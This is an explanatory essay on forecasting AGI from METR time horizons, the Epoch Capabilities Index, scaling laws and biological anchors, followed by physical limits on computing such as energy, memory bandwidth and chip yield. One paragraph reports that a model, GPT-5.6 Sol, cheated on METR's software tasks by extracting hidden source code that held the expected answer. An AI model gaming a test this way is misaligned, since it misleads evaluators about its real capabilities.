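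The human times are a weaker part of the method. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for relying on a very small and unrepresentative group of people. The people METR timed were also new to the problem. Naam reports that a specialist who already knew the field might finish up to ten times faster, so a "month-long" task could take that specialist about two days. If these errors change the human times by the same factor at every task length, they shift all the horizons by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that grow proportionally larger on longer tasks would distort the doubling time, and such errors are possible because METR more often has to guess the human time for its longest tasks.

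### From 12 hours to a working month

The trend comes from plotting each model's horizon against its release date. Lee (2026) lists some of the points in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, these points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

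The slope of the trend depends on the starting year. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, with more tasks and new estimates for 14 of its 33 models. The time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours, it has to grow by a factor of 13.9, which takes 3.8 doublings (log<sub>2</sub>(167/12)).

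| Trend used | Doubling time | Days from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 338 | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 498 | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 745 | February 2028 |

All three dates come from the same measurements. The forecaster has to decide whether the faster recent growth will last, which the trend line can't show. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January release, put recent growth at about ten times a year, compared with three times a year before 2024, but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked, and they could not keep increasing that spending as quickly. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the training compute, a developer can multiply it by 100 while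 only doubling the total, but once it takes half, it can grow little faster than the total.

METR fitted these doubling times before March 2026, when it corrected a modelling error and lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction makes little difference, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and would lengthen an 89-day doubling time measured over two years by about four days.

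Uncertainty about the starting value is more serious. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it reaches one working month in April 2027 starting from the lower figure, or in June 2026 starting from the upper one.

Even an experienced forecaster underestimated how quickly horizons would grow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts her January prediction that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon half as long as her 24-hour forecast. By March, she thought the year-end figure would probably be over 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

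These dates are for a horizon of one working month, not for AGI. If AGI requires the one-year horizon that Kokotajlo guessed for the Automated Coder, the horizon must double another 3.6 times after it reaches a month. That adds 319 days on the fastest trend and about 700 on the slowest, nearly doubling the wait. The measurements don't show whether a month or a year is the better threshold.

The measure also covers only some kinds of work. The tasks in METR's original suite are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. Lee points out that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether they were done well. A system could therefore have a month-long horizon on METR's tasks and still fail at a month of an ordinary job.

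### When the tests run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved most of the suite in the spring of 2026, METR could report only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours.

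Time horizon estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, so at four months per doubling, the scoring of cheating can change the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would.

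Noise can also hide differences that users notice. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially, although the later model was plainly better. METR's chart can therefore show a trend over several years much more reliably than a change of pace over several months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and growth continues at that rate from Astra's release in September, the horizon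 will reach a working month around April 2027. Forty hours is the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below her March guess, although the year isn't over and developers may have stronger unreleased models.

METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If so, the time-horizon trend reflects the kind of work at which AI improves fastest, and an AGI date extrapolated from it will be too early unless AI's judgement catches up.

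OpenAI's own figures suggest that the choice of reliability level can matter too. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting the logistic curve to each month's two figures gives rough horizons. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve.

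This estimate is crude, because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range they cover. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they improved. Still, the estimate helps explain how Naam can find that real-world horizons are growing slowly while others see rapid progress in the same company. Naam puts the present 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the gap stays at 33 times, any milestone would arrive five doublings later, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. If the gap widens, the benchmark's doubling time would be the wrong one to use.

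METR's cost-based measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget below which AI achieves an improvement more cheaply than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while people were spending about $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. A model able to complete a day's programming task could therefore contribute very little to a problem where the easy improvements had already been made.

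### Does the Epoch Capabilities Index confirm the trend?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks so that it doesn't depend on any one test. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, using the values that best reproduce the scores. This puts two AI models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they did take. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 300 wouldn't mean twice the ability of GPT-5.

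According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's own figure.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The conversion rate of five points comes from comparing the two measures on the same AI models, so it would make their past growth match no matter how fast that growth had been. Both measures also rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which developers train their models to do. If AI is improving more slowly at work that nobody can check, neither measure will show it.

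Averaging two equally noisy measures reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only about 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The ECI still helps against errors peculiar to METR, such as a shortage of long tasks. In May 2026, when METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm, Marcus noted that the model was not far off the existing trend on the ECI.

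The two can also miss the same acceleration if companies don't release their best models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal version of the index, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could be read as one jump followed by progress at the old pace, and that the acceleration is clear only with unreleased models included. Some of the increase may have come from greater spending or Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

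### Scaling laws

Time horizons and the ECI track progress over time. Scaling laws instead relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, which gives a reason to expect a trend to continue. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law, in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, when developers choose the model size well and have enough data.

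Under a power law, each equal percentage reduction in loss multiplies the compute required by the same factor. Reducing loss by 10% takes 0.9<sup>−20</sup>, or about 8.2, times as much compute. A further 10% reduction multiplies that by 8.2 again, to about 68 times the original. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the original compute. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in compute, and if that growth slows, progress slows too, even though the law still holds.

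Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated loss into a part that shrinks with more data and larger models and a part that never disappears, because nobody can predict text perfectly. As loss approaches this minimum, each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

A small reduction in errors can still have a large effect on what a system can do. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises the number of steps to 138. In this simple model, every halving of the error rate doubles the time horizon, so the horizon can grow exponentially while the loss falls slowly.

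Scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude in compute, so they are better established than most trends in AI. But they predict loss, and a forecaster still has to assume which loss value corresponds to AGI. No one has established such a value or shown that reducing loss would be enough to produce AGI.

### How fast do errors in technology forecasts grow?

Economists and physicists have tested trend extrapolation on other technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available in an earlier year and comparing it with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas this way on the costs of 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, under which costs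 fall by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well.

The two laws were hard to separate because production had usually grown exponentially as well. If production growth slowed, progress would also slow under Wright's law, but it would continue at the same rate under a trend based on the calendar. Extrapolations of AI progress by date have the same weakness, because spending and compute have grown throughout the period the data cover.

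Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If the yearly shocks have standard deviation *K* and the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* years of data, the typical error when forecasting *τ* years ahead is

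*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, because a small error in the yearly rate adds up over time. This second term grows with the square of the forecast's length, so it dominates long forecasts made from short data series.

As an invented example, suppose a capability doubles twice a year on average, with yearly shocks of 0.6 of a doubling. The table gives the typical forecast error in doublings.

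| Years ahead | 2 years of data | 6 years of data | 24 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The central forecast for four years ahead is eight doublings, or 256 times the present value. With six years of data, the 95% range is about five to eleven doublings, or about 32 to 2,000 times the present value. With only two years of data, the range widens to about four to twelve doublings. A forecaster who uses METR's trend since 2024 instead of the one since 2019 therefore gets a more current but less certain rate.

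Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies. It described the actual errors well once they allowed for shocks that partly persist from one year to the next. With the best-fitting amount of persistence, long-range errors can be up to about 40% larger than the formula above implies.

These results support trend extrapolation in general, but forecasters should be careful about applying them to AGI. The data were the costs of technologies such as solar panels and transistors, which people can measure far more exactly than an AI's ability.

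### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, tried to draw the linking assumption from biology. It combined a trend in affordable compute with a brain-based estimate of the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI, one with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

The requirement starts from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The lifetime anchor is the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that a person's brain, at that rate, uses over 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, about 32 years, to learn what an adult knows. The evolution anchor is the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since neurons first appeared, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Four other estimates fall between these two. Three are for training a neural network that needs about as much compute to run as a brain, and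 one is based on the amount of information in the human genome.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5% weight, the three neural-network anchors 65% together, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. She kept the last 10% for the chance that none of them would be enough. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years until it approached a ceiling. Together, these gave a median date of about 2050.

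As long as all three trends continue, affordable compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold about every 2.6 years. If the estimated compute requirement is off by a factor of ten, the date therefore moves by 2.6 years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, which puts their dates at least 43 years apart. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress by a factor of 65 over five years, which moves the date by nearly five years.

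Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources too differently for us to infer what one requires from what the other uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, how much compute AGI needs depends on the method, and the people who discover the method will be the first to know the amount. He also pointed out that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to forecast human-level machines for around 2010.

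Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation Open Philanthropy had commissioned the report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the estimate was most useful as a rough bound, because if existing methods would work with enough compute, a new discovery could only bring the date forward. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the estimate differently in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022), citing comparisons suggesting that the efficiency of human inventions is usually within a few orders of magnitude of that of their natural counterparts. If so, the brain is at least some guide to the compute needed.

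Yudkowsky's objection seriously weakens the median date, which depends on weights that no observation supports. Karnofsky's bound still holds, but only if existing methods would work at all, which sceptics such as Marcus deny. Alexander's comparisons leave an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude, each equivalent to 2.6 years.

GPT-4 later provided a test of part of the model. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 20 times the raw lifetime figure, and it was not AGI. So the compute of a human lifetime was not enough to produce AGI with the methods of 2023, although a more efficient method might need no more than that. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that a less demanding kind of AI could be transformative.

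### What would count as the trend breaking?

People who rely on a trend should be able to say what would show that it had ended. A fair test needs a predicted range published in advance, tasks hard enough to measure the next models, and fixed rules about cheating and reliability. A single disappointing model isn't enough, because a random walk produces some slow years. A gap in the data isn't enough either, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff may skip some releases.

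If the best horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it should reach about 400 hours by September 2027. With the invented shocks of 0.6 of a doubling and two years of data, the 95% range is about 150 to 1,100 hours, so a best result of 100 hours would suggest that the trend had slowed. But if both measurements were as noisy as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the range would widen to about 50 to 3,000 hours. Only an almost complete stall would then fall outside it, and detecting a moderate slowdown would take several more years or better tests.

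An acceleration would also break the trend. If the horizon passed 3,000 hours within the year, a forecaster who had assumed a constant doubling time would have been wrong about the rate, even if AGI then arrived before the forecast date.

The linking assumption can also fail while the trend continues, if AGI needs a new idea that longer task lengths don't reflect. A forecaster can prepare for this by naming both the required horizon and ordinary work that a system with that horizon should be able to do, such as holding an office job for a month.

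## How do energy, memory bandwidth and chip yield limit computing?

AI progress has so far depended on rapid growth in compute, so a limit on compute could end the trends. Some limits are much firmer than others. A limit set by a law of nature, such as the speed of light, applies to every possible machine. An engineering limit applies to one technology, and engineers can get past it by changing that technology. A supply limit depends on how fast companies can provide power, memory and chips, and it loosens as they build more. Only a limit of the first kind could support the claim that AGI will never arrive. The others can show at most that it won't arrive with present technology or by a certain date.

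### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing the bit means putting the cell into a fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. The cell could have been in two states and can now be in only one, so its entropy has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is

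*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012. Four years later, researchers flipped a tiny magnetic bit using 44% more energy than Landauer's bound, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. Some philosophers of physics dispute the bound's derivation, but most physicists accept it as a law of nature. It covers only operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy. The bound also assumes very slow erasure, and faster erasure takes more energy.

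Today's chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system at 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and 1,200 watts. Dividing the power by the speed gives 2.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per FLOP, about 84 million times Landauer's bound for erasing one bit.

This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one FLOP involves many bit operations. A chip multiplies two numbers much as in long multiplication, by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding the results. In binary, an AND gate multiplies two digits, giving 1 only if both inputs are 1. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so the gate loses information. Multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers takes 16 AND gates and about a dozen small adding circuits, and the number of gates grows with the square of the number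 of digits. If an 8-bit FLOP erases 1,000 bits, its minimum energy is 2.9 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules, and the Blackwell chip uses about 84,000 times that.

### How efficient could ordinary chips become?

Nearly all processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum number of operations per joule such circuits could perform. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They also considered current that leaks through idle transistors, but found it negligible in most cases with modern designs.

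A transistor can't work reliably at Landauer's bound, because random thermal motion would keep changing its state. The chance that heat flips a bit held in place by an energy barrier *E* is roughly e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>. That chance is one half with a barrier of *kT* ln 2, which would make the bit useless, and about 4 in 10<sup>18</sup> with a barrier of 40 *kT*. Ho and colleagues therefore assumed that each switch would use between 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> and 10<sup>−18</sup> joules, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound.

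The energy the wires use depends on their length, their capacitance (how much charge they hold per volt) and the square of the voltage. The table shows the ranges that Ho and colleagues used.

| Quantity | Most efficient case | Least efficient case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> J | 10<sup>−18</sup> J |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per 4-bit FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
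| Average length of each wire | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> F | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> F |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

They drew many random combinations of values from these ranges. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per joule on 4-bit numbers, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction. They calculated that this was about 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time.

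Newer chips don't seem to have used up much of this headroom. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers at 1,400 watts, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule. The estimated limit is about 440 times higher. This gap is larger than the H100's because Ho and colleagues converted the H100's 16-bit figure by assuming that 4-bit operations need only a sixteenth of the energy, and actual chips have gained less than that from shorter numbers. They also report that the efficiency of GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 440-fold improvement would take about 24 years. If the limit were five times higher or lower, it would take about six years more or less.

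The estimate is an engineering limit for digital chips that represent information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and lose the energy of each switching operation as heat. A different technology could exceed it. But chips might stop improving well below it, since the most efficient case assumes that hardly any energy goes into control circuits or fetching data.

Ho and colleagues note that energy sets a floor on the price of computing, even if chips become free. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> joules, enough for about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at the estimated efficiency limit. The electricity for a training run the size of GPT-4's, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would then cost about $120, if 4-bit numbers were accurate enough. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so energy was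 still a small part of the total cost.

Engineers can't make a transistor smaller than an atom, which sets another limit on computing. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and assumed that transistors would stop shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres. It predicted that GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's figures for its GB200 system work out at 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> per chip, already close to the bottom of that range. However, the model excludes tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. With them, the same chip performs over 60 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The model also leaves out stacking circuits in layers. So although the size of an atom is fixed, the predicted ceiling also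 depends on how engineers use transistors of a given size.

### Getting the heat out

A chip turns practically all the electricity it uses into heat. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its main piece of silicon measures 814 square millimetres. Some of the heat comes from the memory beside that piece, but if the silicon gave off all of it, each square millimetre would emit about 0.86 watts, roughly ten times as much as the ring of an electric hob. If the cooling system can't carry the heat away fast enough, the chip must slow down or it will fail.

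Heat is a particular problem for stacked circuits. Ten identical layers produce ten times the heat of one, but the top and bottom surfaces stay the same size, and heat from the middle layers has to pass through the outer ones. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, suggest running stacked logic at a lower speed and voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy needed to charge wires to a quarter, so a stack of slow layers can do more work than one fast layer while producing the same heat.

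Better cooling has already raised the practical limit. Wccftech reports that the main computing units of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, are cooled entirely by water at 45 °C. Gwennap reports in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* that a system built around a single processor the size of a baking pan draws up to 23,000 watts.

Heat removal is an engineering limit on how much computing fits into a given space. It doesn't limit the total, because a company can spread the work over more chips, but signals then have to travel further. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers only 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100's clock, so the laws of nature limit how quickly distant chips can exchange results.

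### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A processor must move numbers to its arithmetic circuits before it can calculate with them, and moving them often takes far more energy than the calculation. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists energy figures for chips made with 7-nanometre technology, which is a few generations old. The table converts these figures to the energy needed to handle one 16-bit number.

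| Operation | Energy (trillionths of a joule) | Compared with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 0.32 | 1 |
| Read from a small memory on the chip | 1.9 | 6 |
| Read from high-bandwidth memory beside the chip | 88 | 270 |
| Read from ordinary computer memory | 325 | 1,000 |

Moving data can take much more energy than doing arithmetic on it, mostly because of the distance it travels. Each time a wire changes from 0 to 1, the circuit must charge the wire's whole length. A typical wire on a chip needs about 0.2 trillionths of a joule per millimetre at one volt, and *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new type of AI processor, uses the same figure for moving a bit within a memory chip. Moving a 16-bit number one centimetre therefore takes about 32 trillionths of a joule, 100 times as much as multiplying and adding it.

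Smaller transistors don't solve this problem, because a wire's capacitance per millimetre barely changes as chips shrink. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports that the energy of arithmetic fell about threefold from 45-nanometre to 7-nanometre technology, while a read from ordinary memory took the same energy as before. Engineers have had more success by bringing the memory closer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips beside the processor, and its newer versions use less energy per bit than the version in the table.

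Moving data also takes time. Memory bandwidth depends on how many connections fit along the edge of a processor and how fast each one can carry bits. Arithmetic circuits fill the processor's whole area, so engineers have found it easier to add more circuits than more connections. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

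### How fast can a model write?

Limited memory bandwidth slows language models most when they generate text. They produce one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read from memory all of the model's active parameters, which are the numbers the model uses for that token.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters of one byte each and runs on the Blackwell chip described above, which can read 8 terabytes a second. The chip must read all 100 gigabytes to generate each token, which takes 12.5 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 80 tokens a second. It also does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. At 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, this takes only 0.04 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

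A company can use the idle circuits by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic time grows with the number of users. Reading and arithmetic take equally long at about 310 users (12.5/0.04), and beyond that arithmetic is the bottleneck.

| Requests served together | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of arithmetic capacity in use |
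|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 3% |
| 100 | 80 | 8,000 | 32% |
| 310 | 80 | 24,800 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25,000 | 100% |

Engineers describe this trade-off with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026) use to compare chips in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. A chip's speed on a task is the lower of its peak arithmetic speed and its bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs per byte. Here the two are equal at 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> divided by 8 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or 625 operations per byte. One user's request involves two operations per byte, so it takes about 310 requests to reach 625.

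The example leaves out the memory that each conversation needs. The chip stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every token. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 3 70B, this cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000. In the example, the parameters fill 100 of the chip's 186 gigabytes of usable memory. If the caches were as large as Llama 3 70B's, the remaining 86 gigabytes would hold about 66 of the shorter conversations or two of the longer ones.

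For each token, the chip also has to read that user's cache, and one read can't serve several users. With 66 short conversations, it would read almost 186 gigabytes at each step, which would lower the speed to about 43 tokens a second per user. *SLIM* (2026), a study of serving many users at once, cites research suggesting that moving these caches becomes the main bottleneck when many users share a system. Model designers have responded by making the caches smaller. One method that Patel and Singh describe shrinks them about tenfold with little or no loss of quality.

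Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The example counts only the active parameters, but memory has to hold all the model's parameters. Different users' tokens also activate different parameters, so serving users together reduces memory reads by less than the table suggests.

Using more chips raises the speed for a single user. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the parameters, they can read them in an eighth of the time and generate up to 640 tokens a second, though exchanging results slows them down. As more chips are added, the time spent on these exchanges eventually cancels out the gains. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on generating text, found that systems with present memory technology level off at about 750 tokens a second per user for a model with 405 billion parameters. It estimated that quadrupling the bandwidth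 would only about triple the speed, and that reaching 10,000 tokens a second would require new algorithms.

Some of those algorithms already exist in part. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all together, so reading the parameters once can produce several tokens. Storing each parameter in half a byte would also raise the example's maximum from 80 tokens a second to 160. Real systems often fall short of such maximums for reasons unrelated to memory, including slow software.

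Memory bandwidth is less of a problem in training. The developer already has the complete text, so the chips can process many tokens in parallel each time they read the parameters. Exchanging results between thousands of chips causes other delays.

Memory bandwidth is mainly an engineering limit, though a shortage of HBM can also make it a supply limit. Nvidia's Rubin chip reads up to 22 terabytes a second, according to Jon Peddie Research. That would raise the example's maximum to 220 tokens a second. The chip's arithmetic speed has improved even more than its bandwidth. Nvidia's figures for a data centre of 40,000 Rubin chips imply that each chip can do 1.75 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so a chip would need about 400 simultaneous requests to use its full arithmetic speed.

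Putting logic directly underneath the memory could shorten the wires further, and Ma and Patterson estimate that it would cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. They note that the chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to keep everything in fast memory on the processor, but language models outgrew the space and both had to add external memory.

### Chip yield

Manufacturers print many copies of a chip on a wafer of silicon, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. A speck of dust or a printing error can ruin a die. The yield is the share of dies that work.

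Suppose defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, and a single defect ruins a die of area *A*. The average die then has *AD* defects. If we divide a die into *n* tiny squares, each has a chance of about *AD*/*n* of containing a defect, so the chance that every square is clean is (1 − *AD*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As the squares get smaller, this approaches

*Y* = e<sup>−*AD*</sup>

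The table uses 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the figure that Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) reports for a 5-nanometre process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

| Area of die | Average number of defects | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% |
| 4 cm² | 0.4 | 67% |
| 8 cm² | 0.8 | 45% |
| 16 cm² | 1.6 | 20% |
| 462 cm² (most of a wafer) | 46 | about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |

Large AI chips have dies of about 8 cm². The usual process can't make them much larger, because the printing machines expose at most 8.58 cm² at a time, according to *CATCH* (2025), a paper on the costs of chip designs.

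Real yields are often somewhat better than the formula predicts because defects tend to cluster, and several defects on the same die ruin only that die. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) accounts for clustering with *Y* = (1 + *AD*/*α*)<sup>−*α*</sup>, where a smaller *α* means more clustering. With *α* = 2, an 8 cm² die yields 51% instead of 45%.

Stacking memory chips lowers yield because every layer has to work. If a stack has twelve layers and each has a 99% chance of working after assembly, the whole stack works 89% of the time (0.99<sup>12</sup>). At 95% per layer, it works only 54% of the time. In a forum comment written when he was a doctoral student, Dettmers argued that the yield of stacked memory was so poor that making it was barely economic, and that yield was unlikely to improve. Manufacturers have since stacked far more than the "couple of layers" he mentioned, and Ma and Patterson list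 up to 16 chips per stack for the newest HBM. But they also report that HBM's cost per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, partly because taller stacks are harder to make.

### Ways round the yield formula

The yield formula assumes that one defect ruins the whole die. Designers can save many defective dies by dividing each die into identical cores, some of them spares. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 cores, but only 132 need to work. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an H100 die has 0.8 defects on average, so the chance of more than 12 is negligible. If each defect damaged only one core, almost every die would be usable, compared with 44% without spares.

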